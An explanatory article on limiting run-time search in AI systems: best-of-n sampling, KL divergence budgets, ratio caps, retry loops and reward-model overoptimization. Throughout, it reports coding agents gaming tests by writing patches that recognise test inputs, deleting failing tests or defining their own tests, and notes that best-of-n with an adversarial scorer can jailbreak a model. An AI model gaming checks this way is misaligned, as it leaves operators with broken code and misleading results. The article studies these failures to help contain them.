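# Limiting how hard an AI system searches at run time: sample counts and divergence budgets

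## Sampling, scoring and selecting: the background

Best-of-n sampling improves an AI model's output without retraining the model. The model produces several complete answers to one request, an automatic scorer rates each answer, and the system returns the highest-rated one. This works because language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated attempts at a task differ and some are better than others. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that this simple method often matches much more expensive techniques that retrain the model.

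The procedure is also a form of optimization. It searches the model's possible outputs for a high score, and it searches harder the more answers it draws. Scores seldom measure exactly what the operators want, so a long enough search will turn up outputs that rate highly for the wrong reasons. To restrain the search, operators can limit how many answers the system draws or how far its choices may depart from what the model would have done without a scorer.

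### Drawing, scoring and selecting in a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and make edits in a code repository. Given a bug report, it works for dozens of steps and produces a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the bug. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The agent made 16 independent attempts at each issue. A stronger model then explored the repository and wrote a checklist for that issue, giving each item a weight of 1, 2 or 3. Another model marked each patch against the checklist, and the patch's score was the total weight of the items it met divided by the total weight of all items. The highest-scoring patch became the agent's answer.

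Hidden tests, which neither the agent nor the scorer could see, determined whether a patch was correct. A patch picked at random from the 16 passed them 39.6% of the time, and the patch with the top checklist score passed 54.2% of the time. Using the hidden tests themselves to choose would have raised the rate to 65.6%. The checklist achieved a little over half of the possible gain over random choice.

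Other systems keep the loop and change the scorer. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), the agent builds up to eight candidate patches and writes its own script to reproduce the bug. It runs the script with the patch applied and again with the patch reverted. If the script fails without the patch and passes with it, the patch scores 1.0, or 1.2 when the repository's existing tests also pass and the script exercises the changed lines. If the script passes with the patch but the second run does not corroborate the result, the patch scores 0.3. If the script is broken, the patch scores 0. Some selectors compare candidates with one another in small groups instead of giving them absolute scores. This avoids the need for a calibrated scale, as the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out, but takes more calls to the scorer.

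Developers also sample, score and select with commercial models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified without extra computation at run time, and 82% in a separate "high compute" setup. According to R&D World, the 82% result came from sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding patches that broke the visible tests, and using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

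A system can sample sequences of actions as well as text. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes agents that rehearse whole sequences of actions in a simulator, which predicts the result of each action and scores the outcome. The system acts in the real environment only after it has chosen a sequence. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, increasing the number of rehearsals from one to sixteen raised success from 52% to 79% on one benchmark and from 52% to 65% on another, AppWorld.

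### The terms, with numbers

A *candidate* is one complete output, such as an answer, a patch or a run of actions, drawn before selection. The *reference policy* is the probability the model gives to each possible output without selection. The *proxy score* is the number used to rank candidates, and *true quality* is how well a candidate does what the operators want.

The hidden tests that decide success on SWE-bench are also a proxy for true quality. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency (they approved only 68% of the human patches that the projects had actually merged). The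 agents had no chance to revise after a review, as a human contributor would, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figure is better evidence of the gap between tests and maintainers' judgement than of what agents could do with feedback.

An invented example makes the remaining terms easier to understand. Suppose a model asked to fix a particular bug always produces one of four patches. One of these, patch D, recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results, so it scores well but fixes almost nothing. The system draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher score.

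| Patch | Chance under reference policy | Proxy score | True quality | Percentile | Chance after selection | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40th | 16% | 0.4 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70th | 33% | 1.1 |
| C | 20% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 90th | 32% | 1.6 |
| D | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100th | 19% | 1.9 |

An output's *percentile* is the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher than it does. Patch B is at the 70th percentile because A and B together make up 70% of what the model writes. Real models have an enormous number of possible outputs, each very unlikely, so an ordinary draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land at any percentile between 0 and 100. Khalaf and colleagues build on this property, which lets an analyst ignore what the outputs contain and study only how selection shifts the percentile.

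The *density ratio* is an output's chance after selection divided by its chance before. Patch A is selected only if both draws are A, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) against 40% for a single draw, so its ratio is 0.4. Patch D is selected whenever either draw is D, and its ratio is 1.9. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, weighted by how often the system selects each output. Here that is 0.16 × ln 0.4 + 0.33 × ln 1.1 + 0.32 × ln 1.6 + 0.19 × ln 1.9, or about 0.157 nats. Undoing the logarithm gives 1.17, which means that a typical selected patch is about 17% more likely than it was under the reference policy. If selection changes nothing, the KL divergence is zero.

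Developers generally want the divergence from the reference policy to be small. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the usual reason, that a policy close to the reference keeps most of the reference model's abilities. Another reason is that operators learned what they know about the model's behavior from the reference policy.

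### The winner's curse

In an auction where nobody knows exactly what the item is worth, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated its value the most, and the winner overpays. Selecting outputs by score has the same problem. Each score is the output's true quality plus some error, so picking the highest score favours both good outputs and errors that raise the score.

For the four patches, the average proxy score under the reference policy is 0.46 and the average true quality is 0.40, a gap of 0.06. Selecting from two draws raises these averages to 0.592 and 0.472, but the gap doubles to 0.12 because patch D, whose score overstates its quality by far the most, becomes nearly twice as likely.

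Decision theorists described the same effect in business planning long before language models. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists their names for it, "post-decision surprise" and "the optimizer's curse", alongside the auction term. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the effect when a language model proposes changes to a system and keeps whichever measures best. Apart from any bias that the selection data share, the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by (1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is how many σ the best of K candidates typically scores above the average. For normally distributed scores, κ is about 0.56 with two candidates and 1.77 with sixteen. If half the variance is noise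 and σ is 1, the overstatement is therefore about 0.28 with two candidates and 0.88 with sixteen.

In that model the true gain also grows, as h² × σ × κ. If the errors are pure noise, unrelated to quality, the selected candidate tends to be worse than its score suggests, but adding a sixteenth candidate still helps on average. The curse does more damage when the system must accept or reject a change. Suppose a change has a true effect of −e and is measured without bias, but with noise whose standard deviation is also e. When it happens to measure as an improvement, the error averages about 1.53e, so the harmful change looks on average like a gain of about 0.53e.

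Systematic errors are worse than noise, and ordinary accuracy checks can miss them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes of treatments spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line can fit the historical data arbitrarily closely, but it slopes upward, so the analyst picks treatment 1, where the realised benefit is zero. The error is in a small region with little historical data, and choosing the treatment with the highest predicted benefit selects a point in that region.

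A similar problem appears in agents that search the web for answers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared ways of selecting one run out of several. Selecting the run with the highest confidence score gave 61.5% correct with four runs and 60.7% with eight, while a perfect selector would have improved from 79.7% to 86.7%. The 0.8-point drop is small and comes from one model on one benchmark. But on the same runs, selecting by how well the retrieved documents supported the answer improved accuracy from 67.4% to 69.3%, so the problem was the confidence score, not the pool of candidates.

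### Two dials, and two ways to set a limit

The first limit is the *sample count*, n, the number of candidates the system draws before it selects one. The operator fixes n in advance, and with n = 1 the system follows the reference policy. The second is the *divergence budget*, the largest divergence from the reference policy that the operator allows. The operator can set it as a limit on the KL divergence, which is an average over outputs, or as a *ratio cap*, which limits the density ratio of every output. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of outputs, impose a ratio cap by construction. Drawing more candidates moves the choice further from the reference policy, but a divergence budget can also limit systems that don't draw and rank candidates.

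Under a strict budget, developers look for the policy with the highest average score among those whose divergence is at most B. Most of the literature instead uses a penalty, maximising the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a weight that the developers choose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as the standard objective for training a model on a learned score, and say the penalty guards against the model drifting away and exploiting the score's weaknesses.

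A high enough score can outweigh the penalty on divergence. In an example adapted from Beirami and colleagues, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability; the bad one scores 0 and the good one 1. With β = 1, the best policy under the penalty gives the good answer 73% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. If the good answer scores 5 instead and β stays the same, the best policy gives it 99.3% of the time, and the divergence rises to 0.65 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two equally likely answers. A hard cap of 0.11 nats would have kept the policy at 73% in both cases.

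For a single request and a fixed scorer, the penalty and the cap produce the same set of policies, and a developer can convert one into the other. The difference matters when the scorer is wrong. Under a penalty, an output that the scorer wildly overrates can justify a large divergence, whereas a cap sets the same limit however high the score is.

### A toy case

A simplified scorer lets us calculate exactly what each setting does. Let u be an output's percentile in the scorer's ranking, written as a fraction. True quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals u up to the 95th percentile, then falls in a straight line to zero at the 100th, following the formula 19 × (1 − u). Quality is therefore 0.40 at the 40th percentile and 0.90 at the 90th, but 0.76 at the 96th, 0.38 at the 98th and 0.19 at the 99th. The best outputs are at the 95th percentile, so the scorer ranks one output in twenty above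 them.

The design resembles an experiment by Khalaf and colleagues. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with a small open model and scored them with a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences). They set true quality equal to the score except in the top-scoring slice, where they made quality fall as the score rose. They tried several sizes for this slice, including 5%. Both the experiment and the toy case have the flaw built in by hand, so neither is evidence that real scorers fail in this way or at this point.

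The toy scorer would look excellent on ordinary outputs. It scores 95% of the model's outputs exactly right, and the correlation between score and true quality across all outputs is 0.90. The reference policy's average quality is 0.475, compared with 0.5 if the scorer had no flaw. An operator who validated the scorer on a few dozen typical answers could easily miss the flaw.

Real scorers can be worse or better than the one in the toy case. They make mistakes at every level of the scale, but some still work well at the top. In Raghavendra and colleagues' coding experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model that fixed fewer of the bugs, patches that passed the hidden tests clustered at checklist scores between 0.85 and 1.0, while failing patches spread widely and often scored around 0.4 to 0.5.

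## What the sample count does to the choice

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n random candidates. Each candidate is equally likely to land at any percentile of the scores, so it falls at or below percentile u with probability u, and all n do with probability uⁿ. The returned output is therefore at or below the 90th percentile 90% of the time with one candidate, 66% with four and 19% with sixteen.

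The chosen percentile has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹, the slope of uⁿ. An ordinary draw has density 1 everywhere on the scale, so this is also the ratio of the two densities. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the best-of-n policy in this form, as the reference policy with every output reweighted by its rank. With sixteen candidates, an output at the 97th percentile becomes about ten times likelier, and an output at the median becomes about 2,000 times rarer. Probability is unchanged at the 83rd percentile and falls for every output below it.

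The average percentile of the chosen output is n/(n+1). To see why, imagine drawing n + 1 outputs and setting one aside at random as a rival. The rival is the best of the whole group with probability 1/(n+1), and otherwise the best of the remaining n beats it. Researchers call the chance of beating a fresh draw the *win rate*. Beirami and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed n/(n+1), though ties can make it lower. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, even an unlimited search has a win rate of only 75%, because the rival is also the better answer half the time and each tie counts as half a win.

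### How much likelier a bad output can become

Since u is at most 1, the ratio n × uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. This cap also holds for a model with a limited set of outputs, where percentiles are not continuous. Let F be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output, and G the share that score strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n returns that output with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. Dividing by its original probability, F − G, gives the sum Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹, which has n terms, none larger than 1. For patch D in the earlier four-patch example, with two candidates, the sum is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, as in the table.

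Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, prove that the cap still holds when scores tie. They also note that the ratio depends only on an output's rank, so a company using a model through an interface that hides its probabilities can still estimate the ratio by sampling more outputs and counting how many score lower.

Capping the number of samples, n, limits how often selection can return something harmful. Suppose the reference policy produces a given kind of bad output with probability e. The system can return a bad output only if it draws one, and it draws none with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. So it returns a bad output with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is never more than n × e. If a coding agent deletes a failing test in one attempt out of 10,000, best-of-16 returns such an attempt at most 0.16% of the time,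 and best-of-100 at most 1% of the time. With 10,000 samples, the limit is about 63%.

This proof makes no assumption about the scorer. The system reaches the limit 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ when the scorer ranks the bad outputs above all others, and some people deliberately use a scorer that does this. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n with an adversarial score is an effective way to jailbreak a model, that is, to get it to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In the toy case from the last section, the flawed region is the scorer's top 5%, so the limit is the exact probability of picking from that region. The probability is 19% for best-of-4, 56% for best-of-16 and more than 99% for best-of-100.

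The limit also applies when the system returns something other than the top-scoring response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) defines a selection strategy as any method, random or not, that returns one of n responses drawn from the reference policy. It gives a minimum number of draws that any such strategy needs to imitate a more concentrated policy. Capping n therefore limits every selector that someone might later plug into the system, including untested ones.

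The bound requires every candidate to come from the same reference policy. The simpler form, n × e, still holds if the candidates resemble one another, because the chances for n draws add up to at most n × e. It can fail if the system changes the prompt between draws. An agent that reads the error message from its first attempt may be much more likely to tamper with the tests on its second, in which case e measured on first attempts will be too low.

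### The divergence formula and its correction

For best-of-n, the logarithm of the density ratio is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. The average of ln u over the selected outputs is −1/n, so the KL divergence comes to

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues list six papers that treated this formula as the exact divergence of best-of-n, and prove that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is again the model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With four candidates, the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As the number of candidates grows, the true divergence rises toward ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.62 at a hundred candidates and keeps growing.

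The formula overestimates the divergence because it assumes that the system can distinguish between all percentiles. An answer that the model gives half the time covers half of the percentile scale, and selection can't favour the top of that half over the bottom. The whole answer gets one average ratio, and averaging removes some of the variation that the formula counts. The four patches show the same effect on a smaller scale. Their divergence with two candidates was 0.157 nats, while the formula gives 0.193.

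Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, reaches the same bound by another route, using the data processing inequality, a theorem that passing two random quantities through the same function can't increase the divergence between them. His version also covers scorers that give different outputs the same score, and it identifies when the formula is exact, which is when there are infinitely many outputs and their scores vary continuously without ties. (He also derives bounds for other divergences.)

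For long outputs, the gap between the formula and the true value is usually tiny. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the gap at sixteen candidates is below 0.0005 nats. Gui and colleagues argue on these grounds that the formula is nearly exact for language models. But for prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula well above the true value at around 20 candidates.

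An operator who calculates the divergence from n therefore errs on the cautious side. Measuring it at a small n and assuming that it has settled is riskier. In another of Beirami and colleagues' examples, a model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off early, near ln 4 (1.39 nats), as the search comes to return the best of the four common outputs almost every time. It stays nearly flat until n approaches 10,000, when the search starts to find the rare output, and then climbs towards 9.2 nats. If the rare output is an exploit, a stable reading at fifty candidates does not reveal it.

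### Average gain against worst case

The formulas give the following values. The last column is the limit 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ for a kind of output that the reference policy produces once in a thousand draws.

| Candidates (n) | Mean percentile chosen | KL bound (nats) | Ratio cap | Highest chance of returning a 1-in-1,000 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.4% |
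| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.62 | 100 | 9.5% |

Going from 1 candidate to 4 raises the mean percentile by 30 points. Going from 16 to 100 raises it by 5 points and multiplies the ratio cap by more than six. The average gain flattens because percentiles stop at 1, while the ratio cap keeps growing in proportion to n. The KL bound grows with the logarithm of n, so 3.62 nats may seem modest to someone who doesn't convert it back into a cap of 100.

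The proxy score keeps rising for longer than percentiles suggest. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 candidates averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 averages 1.77 and the best of 100 averages 2.51. Mroueh proves that for scores with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average gain is at most the standard deviation times the square root of twice the KL divergence. The limits for 4, 16 and 100 candidates are therefore 1.13, 1.92 and 2.69 standard deviations, so best-of-n comes close to the largest gain possible for its divergence. If the scorer occasionally gives extreme marks, the score can rise faster. A rising score does not necessarily mean that the outputs are getting better. On a set of school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found the score still rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

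The ratio cap also limits how much best-of-n can amplify a scorer's ordinary mistakes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a scorer by how often it disagrees with the true ranking about which of two reference outputs is better. Because best-of-n makes no output more than n times likelier, it can multiply this disagreement by at most n. Suppose a scorer orders 1% of pairs wrongly. With nine candidates, the selected output wins 90% of comparisons according to the scorer, so it truly wins at least 81%. With sixteen, the guaranteed figure drops to 78%, and with a hundred there is no guarantee. These figures are minimums, and a scorer whose errors fall mostly on weak outputs will do much better. Sriraman and Block also prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best win rate that any procedure limited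 to drawing and scoring outputs can guarantee, so their result supports setting n carefully rather than abandoning the method.

### Retrying until a check passes

Many systems never set a sample count. A coding agent, for example, may write a patch, run the tests, and try again until they pass. Beirami and colleagues call this *rewind-and-repeat* and show that if each attempt passes with probability p, the loop makes every passing output 1/p times likelier and never returns a failing one. The KL divergence from the model's original distribution is ln(1/p), and the loop needs 1/p attempts on average.

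The operator chooses n in best-of-n, but in a retry loop the number of candidates depends on how difficult the task is. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.5% of its attempts on every task by writing code that recognises the tests, and these cheating patches always pass. Its honest success rate varies from task to task.

| Pass rate per attempt | Average attempts | Density ratio of passing patches | KL divergence (nats) | Accepted patches that cheat |
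|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 1% |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 5% |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 50% |

On any one attempt, the agent is no more likely to cheat on the hard task than on the easy one. But it rarely solves the hard task honestly, so when a loop resamples until an attempt passes, the passing attempt is a cheat half the time. Without a cap, the loop draws the most samples on the tasks the model is least able to do.

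Researchers have found a similar pattern in training, where a model also earns its reward by passing tests. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning with LeetCode programming problems, in which a response could define its own tests. In one set of runs, between 90% and 99% of responses tried this at every level of difficulty, but responses that gamed the tests without solving the problem were about 30 percentage points more common on the hardest third of problems than on the easiest. This was mainly because responses to harder problems less often included a genuine solution as well. The same mechanism applies to retry loops, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because training can also strengthen the habit of gaming tests and a retry loop doesn't.

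*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for test-gaming, found that coding agents gamed the tests far more on ambiguous problems, where an honest reading of the task may not match what the tests expect. The benchmark had only 9 ambiguous problems and 145 unambiguous ones, and the models date from 2025. The rate of gaming generally fell as models solved more problems, but the results do not rule out that gaming was moving to harder tasks.

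*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures the share of confirmed cheats among solutions that pass the visible tests, which is close to the rate of cheating in what a retry loop returns. The highest figure was 41%, for a 7-billion-parameter coding model on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model in an environment built to study cheating, so this is not a typical rate. Pooling solutions across tasks in this way can make a retry loop look safer than it is. Suppose the invented agent makes 100 attempts at the easy task and 100 at the hard one. On average, 51 patches pass and one of them is a cheat, so the pooled rate is 2%. A retry loop returns one patch per task, so the hard task counts as much as the easy one, and the average rate of cheating is about 25%.

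Limiting the number of attempts restores the earlier bound. If the loop gives up after sixteen attempts at the hard task, it returns a cheating patch 7.4% of the time, an honest patch 7.4% of the time, and nothing the other 85% of the time. The chance of returning a cheat is far below the uncapped 50%, but half of the returned patches are still cheats. A reviewer who sees only the accepted patches will notice no improvement in their quality, so it is useful to record the number of attempts with each patch.

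That record also gives an estimate of the divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that if a loop succeeds on attempt M, the average of the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) over runs equals the loop's KL divergence. A patch accepted on the first attempt gives an estimate of 0, and one accepted on the tenth gives 2.83 nats. The estimate from a single run is noisy, but averages over many runs of the same kind of task will show where the system is searching hard.

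For the same average number of draws, a retry loop scores higher than best-of-n but moves further from the reference policy. With a pass rate of 10%, its outputs average a percentile of 0.95 with a divergence of 2.30 nats, while best-of-10 averages 0.91 with 1.40 nats. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n offers the better tradeoff between win rate and divergence, and that retrying gives a higher score for the same compute.

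When operators use both methods, the counts multiply. An agent that picks the best of eight patches, tests it, and runs this process up to five times draws as many as 40 candidates, so its ratio cap is 40. Selection at each step of a task raises the total further. A user who presses "regenerate" until satisfied adds another loop, which the operator's setting for n doesn't include.

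## Why true quality rises and then falls as more candidates are drawn

Drawing more candidates raises the top proxy score on average, even if the scorer is flawed. True quality often rises at first too, but then falls. The arithmetic for the toy scorer from the first section shows how this happens.

That scorer is right up to the 95th percentile, and above it true quality falls steadily to zero. Averaging quality over the best-of-n density, n × uⁿ⁻¹, gives

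19 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / (n + 1).

| Candidates (n) | Average percentile chosen | Average true quality | Chosen from the flawed top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.618 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.719 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.693 | 40% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.626 | 56% |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.473 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.344 | 92% |

Quality peaks at six candidates, and by 31 it is lower than with no selection. An operator who watched only the scorer's rankings would see steady progress throughout. Even at six candidates, the flaw lowers quality because 26% of the selected outputs come from the flawed slice, but six is still the best setting because the other 74% are so much better than an ordinary draw.

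An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores the best one so far. Outputs from the flawed slice have an average true quality of 0.475, the same as an ordinary draw, so if only one candidate has been drawn, replacing it with a flawed one makes no difference on average. After six draws, the best-scoring candidate is usually a sound output with a true quality of about 0.81, and replacing it with a flawed one lowers quality by about a third of a point on average. A seventh candidate slightly lowers expected quality, because the chance that it lands below the 95th percentile adds 0.012 and the chance that it lands above subtracts 0.014.

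If a share s of outputs falls in the flawed slice, quality peaks at roughly √(2/s) candidates, which is 14 for a slice of 1% and about 44 for a slice of 0.1%. Making the flaw fifty times rarer therefore lets the operator draw only about seven times as many candidates before quality starts to fall.

### How many peaks there can be

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that if true quality stays within fixed limits, its average either keeps moving in one direction as the number of candidates n grows or reverses direction exactly once. Which happens depends on how quality changes with score at the two ends of the scorer's ranking.

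| Among the lowest-scoring outputs | Among the highest-scoring outputs | Average true quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises with score | Quality rises with score | Improves throughout |
| Quality rises with score | Quality falls with score | Improves, then declines ("reward hacking") |
| Quality falls with score | Quality rises with score | Declines, then improves ("reward grokking") |
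| Quality falls with score | Quality falls with score | Declines throughout |

The toy case belongs in the second row, but the table describes a curve that includes fractional sample counts below one, which nobody can use. If quality rose only up to the 20th percentile and then fell steadily to zero, the second row would still apply, but average quality would peak below n = 1. One candidate would average 0.100 and two would average 0.080, so the operator would see only a decline.

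The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else. Average quality is then 0.40 with one candidate, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 45 and 0.99 with 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof uses a result about averaging a fixed function, but the function it averages changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if quality itself changes direction at most once as the percentile increases.

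HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best n, looks for a single turning point. But a scorer with several unrelated faults could make quality rise and fall several times as n grows. In that case, a rise and fall measured between 1 and 64 candidates would not show what happens at 1,000.

### Curves measured with learned scorers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues observed this fall in practice in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems, and trained a model, called a verifier, to predict whether a written solution was correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each by its final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on new problems rose as the number of candidates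 per problem increased to 400, then began to drop. They suggested that a wide enough search finds solutions that fool the verifier.

Two other results from the same work fit that explanation. Pairing a large solution-writing model with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a hint that verifiers rely on fairly coarse cues. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer also worked better than picking the highest-scoring one. Most of their experiments used 100 candidates, which captured most of the benefit with modest computation.

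Measuring the whole curve requires true-quality scores for a huge number of outputs, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They selected answers with the proxies and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

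For best-of-n, one formula fitted the results:

R = d × (α − β × d).

R is the gain in gold score over the reference policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at data for up to 1,000 candidates, about 6 nats of KL divergence. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

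In the formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence. The decline can be very gradual because the divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. A curve that peaked at 19 candidates (2 nats) would return to its starting level at about 8,100 (8 nats). The toy case falls faster, peaking at 0.96 nats and losing its whole gain by 2.5 nats.

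Ordinary noise in the scorer can't explain the downturn. Gao and colleagues show that if quality is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent noise that is normal or tightly bounded, true quality always rises with the proxy score, only more slowly. They connect this slower rise with α. They attribute most of β to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where the cues it learned stop working. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They had seen models trained this way write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

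Larger proxies and more training data raised the true-quality curve and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size were barely better than chance. Increasing the answer-writing model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters didn't allow more search before true quality fell. The gain was smaller and the peak came at almost the same divergence, although the experiment compared only these two sizes.

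Gao and colleagues also trained models on the proxy scores with reinforcement learning. The resulting curve followed a different formula, R = d × (α − β × log d), and both the rise and the fall took far more divergence than with best-of-n. An operator who finds that quality peaks at 2 nats under best-of-n therefore can't apply that figure to a model trained on the same scorer. Penalizing divergence during training acted much like stopping the training early and gave no better gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend heavily on the training settings.

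They also caution that the trends in all of these curves may break down for models that can manipulate a scorer deliberately, which their own models were too weak to do.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

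M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to a new prompt. The system has no information about any other response, so it can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM. If response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of that many averages at most σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean, which is the data limit. The divergence budget K separately limits the gain to σ × √(2K), the square-root limit from the previous section. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the data limit is the lower of the two, and further search cannot raise the maximum gain.

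Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%. Then 10,000 comparisons support at most 5.3 nats of divergence, or about 550 candidates in best-of-n, and 100,000 comparisons support at most 7.6 nats, or about 5,400 candidates. These limits assume that the data is used ideally and that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it. Real scorers can go wrong with far fewer candidates.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It describes how the gain levels off, but not the decline that follows if the search continues.

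Khalaf and colleagues tested both kinds of scorer, one with a built-in flaw and one with the natural errors of a trained model. In the 60,000-response experiment from the first section, which used the built-in flaw, average true quality rose and then collapsed as n grew. When the flaw affected only the top 5%, a softer rule that sometimes passes over the highest-scoring response gave about 10% more true quality than best-of-n from around 50 candidates.

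The trained scorers followed Gao's design. They were proxies with only 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 preference pairs. The labels were either accurate or had noise in 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In runs where true quality rose and then fell, an ordinary search over settings could find the peak. Where the proxy was at odds with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no selection. An operator could not tell from the proxy scores alone which kind of scorer they had.

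Publicly released reward models show the same pattern on questions with a definite right answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and selected among them with the OASST reward model. MATH-500 is a set of hard maths problems, and BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

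| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On one question, the reward model ranked a long, methodical, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and on another it ranked a short, correct answer 976th.

Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by marking down unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's ordinary answers to GSM8K questions. The network's error is large when an answer is unlike those, so they subtracted the error from the answer's score. On GSM8K, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the combined score peaked at 18.5% and fell to 11.0%. Selecting by familiarity alone, without the reward model, peaked at 22.9% and was still 22.1% at 512,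 so including the reward model made selection worse on those tasks.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

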